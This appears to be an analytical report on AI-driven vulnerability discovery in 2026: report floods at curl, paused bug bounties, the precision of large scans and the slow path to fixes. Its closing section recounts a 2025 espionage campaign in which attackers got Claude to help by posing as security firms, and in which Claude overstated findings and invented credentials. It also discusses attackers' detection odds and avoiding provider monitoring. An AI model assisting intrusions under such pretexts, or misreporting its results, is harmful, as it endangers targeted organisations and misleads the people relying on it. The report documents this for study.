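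The shift from invented flaws to harmless bugs has made wrong reports more work for the teams that receive them. A team can drop an invented flaw as soon as somebody shows that it isn't there. A harmless bug takes at least as long to understand, because the bug is real. The team then has to decide whether anyone could abuse it, and usually still wants to fix it. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix.

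The team does get a better program in return, but Stenberg doubts how much better, since AI tools tend to find problems that no user has ever run into. Many depend on combinations of options that nobody would use, or on something that fails every time, which a programmer would notice at once. On 5 December, his *Daniel's week* email (2026) reported a second batch of 25 findings, all rated low, which the team put off until after its next release. He had already written that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

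### The flaw that made ignoring reports impossible

The same service had found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used it to find and report CVE-2026-92392, a flaw that makes curl keep using memory after releasing it. A malicious server could exploit this during an upload and, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer sending the file. The curl project rated the flaw high rather than critical because a successful attack requires many conditions to line up, and an attempt would most likely cause a crash. The project had published only two other high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021.

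This report was also excellent, with a complete environment in which the team could reproduce the attack. The maintainers confirmed it within hours, shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six, and shipped the fix on 14 October. In *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026, Stenberg counted 24 vulnerabilities published with that release. curl also joined OSS Scanner because of the find, according to his email of 14 November 2026.

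An empty list from one strong scanner did not mean that curl had no serious vulnerabilities left. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) quotes a post of 24 August, three weeks before Tong's report, in which Stenberg said that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's security scanner showed an empty list. AISLE then scanned curl and sent 29 reports, six of which (21%) became CVEs. Fort works for AISLE and had reason to advertise the contrast, but the dates are public.

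A project that had stopped reading AI-written reports would have missed Tong's. In October Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months and that AI had played some part in every one. If one report in 500 is as serious as Tong's and each takes four hours to review, finding it takes 2,000 hours, or a year of one person's work. That is a small amount of work for software with an estimated 30 billion installations. However, a handful of maintainers have to do it, and nearly all of the benefit goes to the people who use curl.

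The maintainers have other reasons to keep reading reports. Some of them sell support for curl and have promised their customers secure releases. The project considered dismissing every low-severity report, but reporters can appeal through the CVE system, and if curl refuses to assign a CVE number to a real vulnerability, somebody else can. Defending a rejection can also take the maintainers longer than assessing the report did. In February 2026, one reporter appealed over a bug in how curl handles web addresses that begin with a dot. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, asked curl for its reasons three times before agreeing in June that the bug was not a vulnerability.

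### Other programmes

Few organisations publish how many of the reports they receive turn out to be wrong. Ellis says that bounty platforms handle reports for customers they can't name, and that most vendors lack either the data or the wish to show it. Microsoft is an exception, because it receives, checks, fixes and pays for its own reports. Ellis relays figures from Joe Miller's conference talk about running Microsoft's queue. Submissions have grown tenfold, to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" peaked at 42% and has dropped to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue doesn't exist.

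At 24%, Microsoft's engineers disprove about 2,400 reports a month, which is full-time work for some 15 people. When the queue was a tenth the size, even the peak rate of 42% would have meant only 420 such reports. The reports became more accurate while the time spent on wrong ones grew almost sixfold. (The other 76% are not all vulnerabilities, since a harmless bug also gives engineers something to fix.)

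Duplicate reports add to the problem, although the only duplicate rates come from individual maintainers. In the weekly counts in Adventures in Nodeland, roughly one report in eight is a duplicate.

Several programmes have stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Google paused new vulnerability reports to its open-source bounty on 1 October 2026, citing a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. It still accepts reports about the supply chain (the systems that build and distribute the software), and Google expects to announce a new format in early 2027. Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, suspended its payments for a similar reason, according to heise online's *Due to AI*.

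The Internet Bug Bounty, which paid for flaws found in many widely used open-source projects, stopped taking submissions on 27 March 2026. HackerOne, which runs it, said AI had expanded discovery beyond what open-source projects could repair. The programme had spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that Node.js, a system for running web applications, lost the funding for its rewards as a result, though it still accepts reports. A more accurate scanner would help Google and Nextcloud but make the Internet Bug Bounty's problem worse.

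*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey in which the Linux Foundation questioned 234 people who contribute to or maintain open-source software. On projects with over 50 contributors, the people in charge put the share of incoming code changes that were low quality or AI-generated at nearly a third, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Burnout was the top concern on the large projects, while people on smaller ones worried more about code quality.

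These numbers are respondents' estimates, and they cover proposed code changes rather than vulnerability reports. They also group bad changes with AI-generated ones, although curl's experience shows that AI-written work can be good. The survey is more useful as evidence about who does the checking. The large projects had the most reviewers but also the most complaints about slow reviews, so the extra people had not absorbed the extra work. The same maintainers often handle both proposed changes and vulnerability reports.

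### Demanding proof

Requiring a proof of concept guards against invented flaws only if somebody runs it, since fake reports can include one too, as an HTTP/3 report did in 2025. Nextcloud asks reporters to verify their findings by hand and attach screenshots, but screenshots are no harder to fake than debugger output.

In March 2026 Google asked for better evidence for some categories of report. CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) gives two examples that are hard to fake: a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for feeding open-source programs unusual input until they misbehave, and a fix that the affected project has already accepted. *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (Keverenge, 2026) links this step, which followed a surge of invented and low-impact reports, to the freeze in October. Either the rule covered too few reports or people ignored it,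 and someone still has to take a moment to reject each report without proof.

Requiring proof does much less to filter out harmless bugs. All 45 findings in the OSS Scanner batch came with reproducers, but 36 were harmless. The requirement no longer limits the number of reports either, because a reporter can get a reproducer from an AI system with "a prompt or two", in Stenberg's words. As at Cloudflare, a strict rule also turns away real flaws that are hard to reproduce, and in a public programme it turns away flaws spotted by people who lack the skill to build a demonstration. The requirement is still worthwhile for curl because the team needs a test case for the fix anyway.

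### Screening the reporters

Stenberg first tried to screen out AI-written reports. He added a question to the submission form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. An effective ban on AI would now reject every report curl gets, including the one from Tong.

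curl currently asks for something more modest, that reporters explain the problem briefly in their own words. This doesn't test whether the finding is right, but it saves reading time, and somebody who can't summarise a flaw has probably not understood it.

Some programmes limit researchers with a low reputation, or let each person have only one report open at a time. Ranking researchers by reputation makes sense where the same people report often, as on the big bounty platforms. It works badly for curl because most of its reports come from people who have never sent it one before. A newcomer's report of a serious flaw would wait behind a regular's report of a trivial one. Ellis accepts such limits as a temporary measure but calls them the wrong long-term answer, because a vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. He would rather give researchers better education and tools before they submit.

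### Changing the price of a report

Ending payment removes the reason to send a report that is almost certainly wrong. It is hard to say how much this helped curl, because the bounty ended just as AI models were getting much better at finding flaws, and the quality of reports improved within about two months. An audience member at Stenberg's talk worked on a project that had seen a 600% increase in reports even though it had never paid for them.

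The contrast between Google and curl is weaker evidence than it first appears. In October 2026 Google, which was still paying for reports, called the vast majority of its submissions invalid, while curl, which paid nothing, called its own typically accurate. But if "valid" means a real vulnerability, the vast majority of curl's reports were also invalid, so the two queues may have been more alike than the statements suggest. Microsoft still pays, and its share of empty reports fell.

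Researchers who earn their living from bounties have less reason to look at a project that doesn't pay. Some of the unpaid work continues because companies such as Anthropic and AISLE want to improve and advertise their scanners. Curl has benefited from this work, but less famous projects can't count on getting it.

Charging for reports would directly raise the cost of sending them. A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested a $10 fee, with $20 back if the bug is real, so sending a report would be profitable only if it had a better than even chance of being right. A fee deters fewer reports when the reward is large. With a $500 bounty, a $10 fee discourages only reports with less than a 2% chance of being right, so somebody with a scanner that is right 5% of the time would still make an average of $15 per report. A fee of $36, Contrast Security's estimate of the cost of one check,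 would raise that threshold to about 7%.

The bigger difficulty is deciding how to treat bugs that are real but harmless. If Anthropic had sent its 45 findings under the reader's scheme, it would have paid $450 and got back $100 if only vulnerabilities counted, or $820 if any real bug did. Reporters and maintainers would have a financial stake in the classification they already argue about most. A project that keeps the fee for each rejected report also gives honest researchers a reason to doubt its verdicts. Volunteers who expect nothing for their help might stop offering it.

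### Taking fewer reports, or taking them in public

A limit on the number of reports reduces the work, but it turns away real and wrong reports alike, so the remaining ones are no more accurate. If curl had accepted one finding at a time from OSS Scanner and spent two days on each, the 45 findings would have taken three months. That delay would do little harm with minor findings, but the sender has to know which ones are minor. Stenberg says it is basically unheard of for a researcher to understate a problem, so when a reporter rates a flaw low, curl's maintainers can fairly safely leave it until later, as they did with the December batch.

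A complete pause offers no such protection. Nothing visibly went wrong during curl's month-long pause, and no emergency required a CVE, but nobody can yet tell whether attackers found anything during that time. If Tong had found her flaw in July, she would have had no ordinary way to report it to the project.

Handling minor reports in public does not change the number of false positives. Stenberg also concedes that each report takes as much work as before, but he hopes more people will share it. Early signs are good. The eight reports in the third week of November turned out not to be vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 that converting them to ordinary bugs took almost no effort. Volunteers have been picking up the open issues. By 21 November, more than 200 people had contributed code to curl in 2026, a record for the project.

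The policy gives attackers more time to study real flaws before users have the fix, so curl applies it only to the less severe ones. How much the secrecy protected users depends on how often attackers find the same flaws on their own. Stenberg says researchers feed the new fixes to their AI systems after every release to look for related mistakes, and he hopes open discussion will make some of that scrutiny happen earlier.

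## How accurate the large AI scans of 2026 were, and what happened to their findings

In 2026, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies scanned large amounts of software with AI, and several reported that most of the findings were correct. Academic tests of AI detectors gave much worse results. The companies used better models and more checking, but their figures also depend on who judged the findings and by what standard.

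### Detectors on whole projects

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, tested eleven tools on whole programs instead of short snippets. Five come from research groups and combine a language model with program analysis, four are conventional static analyzers, and two are general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The study first appeared in January 2026, and the researchers have since added newer models.

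The tools searched 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including several parts of the Linux kernel. In each, they looked for one type of flaw, such as a memory leak. Nobody knows how many flaws these projects contain, so the researchers measured precision but not recall. They report precision as a false discovery rate, the share of warnings that are wrong.

| Tool | AI model | Wrong warnings, C and C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
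|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit (research tool) | GPT-5.4 | 95% | not applicable |
| IRIS (research tool) | GPT-5.4 | not applicable | 79% |
| CodeQL | none | 86% | 77% |
| Semgrep | none | 100% | 93% |

The two agents' rates are based on few warnings. Codex gave 44, of which 35 were right, and Claude Code gave 131, of which 28 were right. If it costs $36 for an engineer to check each warning, as Contrast Security assumed, a real finding costs about $49 with Codex and $177 with Claude Code, including AI fees.

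Codex used its tools (to open files or search the code, for example) about 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code. This caution may cause it to miss more vulnerabilities. In a separate test on 265 known vulnerabilities, Codex found 165 and Claude Code found 192.

Codex also labelled the study's warnings, including its own, as right or wrong. People checked 621 of the 6,442 labels and agreed with 94% of the ones they checked. For each tool and project, they sampled up to five warnings with each verdict, which should cover nearly all of the 44 from Codex.

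The researchers sorted 5,896 false positives by cause. In 63%, the tool had mistaken a harmless piece of code for a dangerous one. For example, one model mistook a variable named "new" for newly allocated memory and warned that the memory might be missing. In another 15%, the tool had not checked enough of the surrounding code. Claude Code reported a memory leak in the Linux kernel because one function could stop early without releasing some memory, but the function that called it released it afterwards. In 9%, the tool had overlooked a safeguard.

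These shares mostly reflect the noisiest tools. IRIS, running on the older GPT-4, produced almost a third of all the false positives. With GPT-5.4, it gave 268 warnings instead of 2,789 and still found at least as many real flaws. It found 57, compared with 42 in the sample of GPT-4 warnings that the researchers judged.

This study also counted a warning as right if the code had a flaw of the requested type, which was generous because some of these types, such as memory leaks, often don't matter for security.

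### Project Glasswing's precision

Much larger numbers come from Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), the model had found 23,019 candidates by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had reviewed 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

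The 90.6% therefore describes under 8% of the candidates, all from among those the model considered most serious. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 highly rated candidates and estimated that nearly 3,900 of them were serious vulnerabilities. This estimate is sound only if the reviewed candidates resemble the rest of the 6,202.

Very little is known about the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings. Ulrich Lang cited a count of 1,726 valid findings out of 1,900, which seems to include every severity level. If that count dates from the same day, the firms had reviewed 148 lower-rated findings and accepted 139, or 94%. That would mean the model was no worse at finding minor flaws, at least by the firms' standard.

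By that standard, a finding is valid if the bug is real. Anthropic (2026) explains on its public dashboard that this includes bugs somebody had already reported and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because the project's threat model excludes them or outsiders can't normally reach the code. Duplicates and unreachable flaws therefore raise the reported precision, although they waste a maintainer's time much as false positives do. Anthropic says it relies on the firms because it learns the maintainers' opinion only later, and it recommends the number of patches as a more reliable measure.

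On 2 November the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

### The dispute over the ledger

Anthropic keeps most of the findings secret until maintainers have had time to fix them. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that outsiders had to trust the company's numbers. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity findings Anthropic had reported, and most of the rest were still within the usual 90 days for a fix.

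For many findings, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the finding's full description. When it later releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed. A public ledger lists the hashes and the status of each finding.

After the ledger's first big update, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared it with Anthropic's claims. Of the 2,736 entries, 202 were fixed and 245 withdrawn. Patrick Garrity doubted the 91.4% precision Anthropic was then reporting because more findings had been withdrawn than fixed.

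That comparison is weak evidence about precision, because fixes are slow and a low number of them doesn't show that the findings are wrong. Withdrawn entries made up 9% of the ledger. If all of them were false positives that the reviewers had missed, precision would fall from 91.4% to about 83%, and most of the findings would still be correct.

Many withdrawals probably have other causes. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) is the closest thing to a reply. According to its glossary, the company withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, if the finding duplicates a known issue, or if somebody edits the description, which creates a new hash and a new entry for the same flaw. The page also gives some support to Garrity's suspicion that the data needed more checking. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other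 findings.

Garrity's point about severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, so the maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings. The outside firms agreed more often, keeping a high or critical rating for 69% of the findings they had judged real. The firms and the maintainers did not rate the same set of findings, so the gap between them may be smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

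Garrity also found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, and that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched when the ledger listed 202 as fixed. His employer, VulnCheck, sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits when others' ratings look unreliable. But his figures come from Anthropic's own ledger, and he calls AI tools incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

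### What other organisations counted

About 30% of the AI findings at Palo Alto Networks were wrong. The company was judging findings about its own products, and its staff know how those products work and which behaviour is intended, so their standard may be stricter than an outside reviewer's. Axios reports that the company found 75 bugs this way, compared with five to ten in a normal month, and that the error rate fell as it trained the model on the environment it was searching. Cisco, which also makes network equipment, wrote in its guide to using such models that their claims are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

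Mozilla reported how many vulnerabilities it fixed, not what share of the AI's reports were correct. It found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, it had confirmed 22 with Claude Opus 4.6. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that total security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and he credits both the new model and the software Mozilla built to run it. False positives can't easily inflate a count of fixes, but without the number of reports we can't tell how many wrong ones Mozilla's engineers had to read.

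The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects, scanned 230 code repositories with Claude Mythos 5 over three days in August. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) does not give a precision either. It explains that the foundation ran the scan itself because outsiders were going to send AI-written reports anyway, and even the constructive ones could take too much time to review. The foundation preferred to run the analysis on terms the projects had set, including threat models written beforehand. A reviewer with a threat model can settle more findings without asking the maintainers, though this doesn't reduce the number that need a decision.

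GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, did most of the checking before contacting anyone. Their pilot used MDASH, which Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes as a pipeline that takes in code and outputs only findings it has validated. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot cut thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings reached a maintainer.

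商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft security model scanned the code, and GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix before reporting it. They spent about two days per project, or roughly an hour per report if that figure means one person's time. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems.

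The 5% doesn't measure the precision of the raw findings, because the researchers also removed duplicates and may have held back minor problems. The precision of the 99 reports is at least 56%, because maintainers are unlikely to have fixed problems that didn't exist. It may be close to 100%, but the published results don't show how many reports the maintainers rejected.

The figures for the different scans are not measures of the same thing:

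| Scan | Who judged | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on 24 projects | Codex, with human checks | A flaw of the requested type | 80% |
| Claude Code on 24 projects | Codex, with human checks | A flaw of the requested type | 21% |
| Glasswing, high and critical candidates, May | Mostly outside firms | A real bug, even if known or unlikely to get a fix | 91% |
| Glasswing, high and critical candidates, May | Mostly outside firms | A real bug of high or critical severity | 62% |
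| Palo Alto Networks | The company itself | Not stated | about 70% |
| OSS Scanner on curl | Maintainers | A vulnerability | 11% |
| OSS Scanner on curl | Maintainers | Any genuine problem | 91% |
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | Maintainers | A problem fixed so far | 56% |

The two rows for curl cover the same 45 findings under different standards, so the choice of standard alone can change a scan's precision by a factor of eight. The outside firms in Glasswing used a standard close to "any genuine problem" and got a result close to curl's under that standard. Both results suggest that the newest models seldom report flaws that don't exist.

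### From report to installed fix

Once a finding is confirmed, a defender still has to get rid of the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard shows how few findings have got that far:

| Step | Findings on 2 November 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 17% of candidates |
| Judged real | 6,009 | 94% of those reviewed |
| Sent to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31% of those judged real |
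| Sent to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 | 8% of candidates |
| Sent to maintainers in total | 5,087 | 13% of candidates |
| Answered by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71% of those sent |
| Known to have a patch | 629 | 12% of those sent |

False positives account for the smallest loss in the table, 367 findings. Review holds back far more, because a firm has to reproduce each problem, rate its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. Anthropic says this is the step that limits its pace, and that many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity. That probably explains most of the 4,147 findings that the firms judged real but that don't appear among the reviewed reports.

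Maintainers' capacity also limits the pace. In its policy on reporting flaws, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises to match the number of reports to what maintainers can handle, and by May several had asked the company to slow down. Designing a patch for a high or critical flaw took two weeks on average. An ImageMagick maintainer in the Microsoft pilot said just reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 to 60 minutes. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library also in the pilot, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depends on the maintainers' limited time.

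After writing a patch, developers have to test it, and then users have to wait for a release. Of the 55 problems fixed in the Microsoft pilot, only 14 had reached a released version by mid-November. Many projects release on a schedule, and an extra release for every minor flaw would give the project and its users more work.

Maintainers don't control the last step, in which users install the release. For this reason, the security consultancy SRLabs (2026) argues that the number of vulnerabilities found is not an outcome. Anthropic likewise notes that its count of patches doesn't show how many people have installed them.

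The figure of 629 known patches is too low in some respects, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and many of the reports are recent. But many older findings also have no known patch. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings and knew of 97 patches (quoted in Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those findings, 61% of the findings would still have had no known patch after more than five months.

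Over the same period, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day and learned of about three patches a day. The number of reported findings without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

Companies that scan their own code fix vulnerabilities faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a scanning tool for businesses, its users patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities with Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic attributes the speed to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers and a formal disclosure process.

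### What perfect precision would save

Checking costs *c* per finding and a share *p* of the findings is real, so each real one costs *c*/*p* to identify. Adding the cost *F* of the fix gives

cost of one fixed flaw = *c* / *p* + *F*

Suppose that a check costs $36 and a fix takes one working day, or $576 at Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour:

| Precision | Checking, per real flaw | Fixing | Total |
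|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $360 | $576 | $936 |
| 50% | $72 | $576 | $648 |
| 90% | $40 | $576 | $616 |
| 100% | $36 | $576 | $612 |

Raising precision from 10% to 90% would save about a third of the total cost. Raising it from 90% to 100% would save $4, or 0.6%. If each check took four hours instead of half an hour, that second increase would save 3.6%. Even if fixes were free, it would save at most 10%, because only one check in ten goes to a wrong finding. Halving the time per fix would save 47% at 90% precision.

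The same arithmetic applies to outside review. The firms in Glasswing had to review about 17 findings to remove one false positive. At $36 per review, each removal costs about $625 and saves $288 of maintainer time if a report takes four hours to assess. When so few findings are false, review done only to filter them out loses money unless a maintainer's hour is worth more than twice a reviewer's. It may be, since a company can hire more reviewers more easily than it can hire someone who knows an old project as well as its maintainer. The firms also reproduce the problem and correct its severity, which helps with the correct findings.

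In October Anthropic began letting projects opt in to OSS Scanner reports that nobody has reviewed (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The reports come with proposed fixes, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*, so the service is meant to reduce the larger of the two costs.

The security company Trail of Bits also supplies fixes. It had opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) by the time it presented its programme for open-source software in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026). Its running tally, *Issues found*, has since reached 2,036 potential bugs in 70 projects. Maintainers have accepted fixes for 466 of these (23%), and 213 more fixes await a decision. The total includes reports closed during triage, so these figures don't measure precision.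 The share with an accepted fix is about twice that in Glasswing, but the two programmes chose different projects and began at different times.

This assumes that the 90% counts only flaws worth fixing. If it also counts harmless bugs, defenders waste effort on fixing rather than checking. Fixing all 41 genuine problems in the OSS Scanner batch for curl, at one day each, would cost about $5,000 per vulnerability, because only five of the 41 were vulnerabilities. A scanner that correctly separated vulnerabilities from harmless bugs could save most of that, even with the same precision for genuine problems. An attacker with the same list would save less, because attackers don't fix the bugs.

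### Whether fixes use up the supply of flaws

Fixing flaws takes a lot of work, but it can give defenders a lasting gain. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and once the maintainers fix one, no attacker can use it against computers that have installed the update. Attackers then have to find another, which gets harder as fewer remain. If defenders keep removing flaws faster than programmers add them, an attacker with the same tools will eventually find almost none. Anthropic and Wiblin both expect software to become much more secure this way after a dangerous interim period.

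How far the supply falls depends on two rates. Suppose programmers add *n* flaws a year, and the maintainers find and fix a share *r* of all the flaws present by the end of each year. In the long run, the number left after each year's fixes settles at

flaws left = *n* · (1 − *r*) / *r*

| New flaws a year | Share fixed each year | Flaws left in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 |
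| 60 | 50% | 60 |
| 60 | 10% | 540 |

The first two rows show the hopeful case, in which AI scanning raises the share of flaws fixed from 10% to 50% and the number left falls by almost nine tenths. In the third row, most of that gain disappears if AI also helps people write six times as much code with the same number of flaws per line.

That increase is plausible. Madelyn Olson, who helps maintain the database Valkey, writes in *Security Learnings from the Open Source Front Line* (Olson, 2026) that incoming code grew by 500%, or sixfold, during the project's last six-month release cycle, while the number of individual changes grew by 55%. Maintainers may reject much of this code, and AI-written code could turn out to have fewer flaws per line if developers scan it before release. But somebody has to review it, often the people who would otherwise be fixing old vulnerabilities.

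There are some signs that the supply is shrinking. Scanners that had found many flaws in curl returned empty lists in August, and its December batch contained only findings rated low. Duplicates point the same way. If two independent searches find 100 and 80 flaws with 40 in common, the second search found 40% of what the first did. It probably found about 40% of all the flaws, which puts the total at around 200. In general,

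estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

The more often different finders report the same flaws, the fewer undiscovered flaws probably remain. Anthropic has found many duplicates even among its own reports. However, similar models tend to find the same flaws, so frequent duplicates may only mean that these models have found nearly all the flaws that models like them can detect.

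A better model can find flaws that its predecessors missed. Mythos Preview led to more than ten times as many fixes in Firefox as Claude Opus 4.6 had two versions earlier, and AISLE found six more vulnerabilities in curl after the other scanners' lists had yielded none. Each new generation of models therefore gives defenders more flaws to fix, and gives attackers the same flaws if they get the model at the same time. Early access, such as Glasswing's partners had, helps defenders more if they can fix the flaws before a comparable model becomes public. Eric Rescorla, whose paper questioned the value of hunting for security holes, found no clear evidence in older vulnerability records that the supply of flaws was shrinking.

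Some fixes don't last, as tests by Heldt and colleagues showed. A fix can also introduce a new flaw, as the one wrong patch in curl's batch would have done.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anil Madhavapeddy argues, in an article summarised in InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), that AI agents can turn such clues into working exploits, so projects have less time between disclosing a flaw and facing attacks on it. Somebody who updates the same day is permanently rid of the flaw, but a hospital that takes more than a year to update still has a flaw that few people knew about before the fix and that anyone can now look up.

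## What wrong leads cost attackers

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language, writes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that attackers "probably have the same triage bottleneck as the defenders do." Anyone can run a capable language model on a program and get a list of possible flaws, so the hard part is now working out which of them are real.

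He says this in passing, without evidence, in a short essay about whether maintainers still owe reporters a quick answer. It can't be exactly right, because an attacker who stops at the first exploitable finding makes only a fraction of the defender's checks. But the earlier example of 200 candidates counted only the effort of checking, and assumed that an attacker can check a finding as easily as a defender can. In a real attack, a wrong lead can do more than waste the attacker's time.

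### Where a wrong lead hurts

An attacker who can't get a copy of the software has to test leads on the target itself. Even when the software is public, the attacker may not know which version the target runs or how its operator has set it up.

An exploit also has to do more than a proof of concept. A maintainer who sees a test program crash the software knows that the bug is real and can start on a fix. An attacker needs the exploit to work on somebody else's machine, with its protections switched on, and without crashing it, because a crash can end the attacker's access and prompt an engineer to investigate. CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, studied the files of a group that attacked Mexican government and financial institutions and found that the group had rewritten public proofs of concept so that they would not crash their targets.

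Failed attempts can also give the attacker away. Suppose an attacker tries one lead after another on a single target. Each lead works with probability *p*, and each failure has a probability *d* of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. An attempt that fails unnoticed leaves the attacker where they started, so only the successes and the noticed failures affect the outcome:

P(getting in before being noticed) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)·*d*)

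| Share of leads that work | 1% of failures noticed | 5% noticed | 20% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 72% | 34% | 11% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 83% |
| 90% | over 99% | 99% | 98% |

The top row uses the share of exploitable findings in the example of 200 candidates. If the defenders notice one failure in five, an attacker who works through that list has an 11% chance of getting in. Tencent's AI filter would remove most false alarms and raise that chance to about 48%. Higher precision therefore helps this attacker a lot, while a defender can check a wrong finding without risking being shut out of their own code. The rates at which defenders notice failures are invented, and nobody seems to have published real ones.

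The formula assumes the attacker cares about one target. An attacker with ten thousand targets loses very little when one of them notices and blocks the attack.

An attacker can also base the next steps of an attack on an AI agent's false report of success, such as a claim to have stolen a working password. The best-documented example comes from a 2025 espionage campaign.

### A campaign that had to check its own AI

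Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people chose the targets and approved the riskier steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

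Claude frequently overstated what it had found and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to validate everything it reported, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic doesn't say how many claims were false or how much time the group lost on them. Its examples suggest that human review was quick. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and testing it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the result. By comparison, an engineer at Microsoft needs at least an hour to establish that a reported issue doesn't exist.

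Many of an attacker's false leads are also easy to test. An attacker can check a stolen password by trying to log in with it, though a failed attempt on a live system leaves a trace. To test exploits, the group's system waited for the attacked machine to contact it, which is harder to fake than a written claim of success. These tests resemble XBOW's validators.

The campaign's operators had persuaded Claude to help by claiming to work for legitimate security companies, but Anthropic eventually detected them because of their sustained activity, which peaked at several requests per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts and notifying victims. In a later study, it analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Every wrong lead that an attacker follows on a commercial model adds to the activity its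 provider can see. An attacker can avoid this exposure by running an open model on their own computers, though usually with some loss of quality.

Anthropic is the only source for most of this, and it sees only what people do with Claude. The Stack, a technology news site, reported growing criticism, including from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies". Anthropic's passage about false results is among the more believable parts of its account, since it makes the attack look less alarming. But it describes 2025 models. Newer ones seldom invent flaws in source code, as the scans of curl showed, so attackers probably face fewer false claims now.

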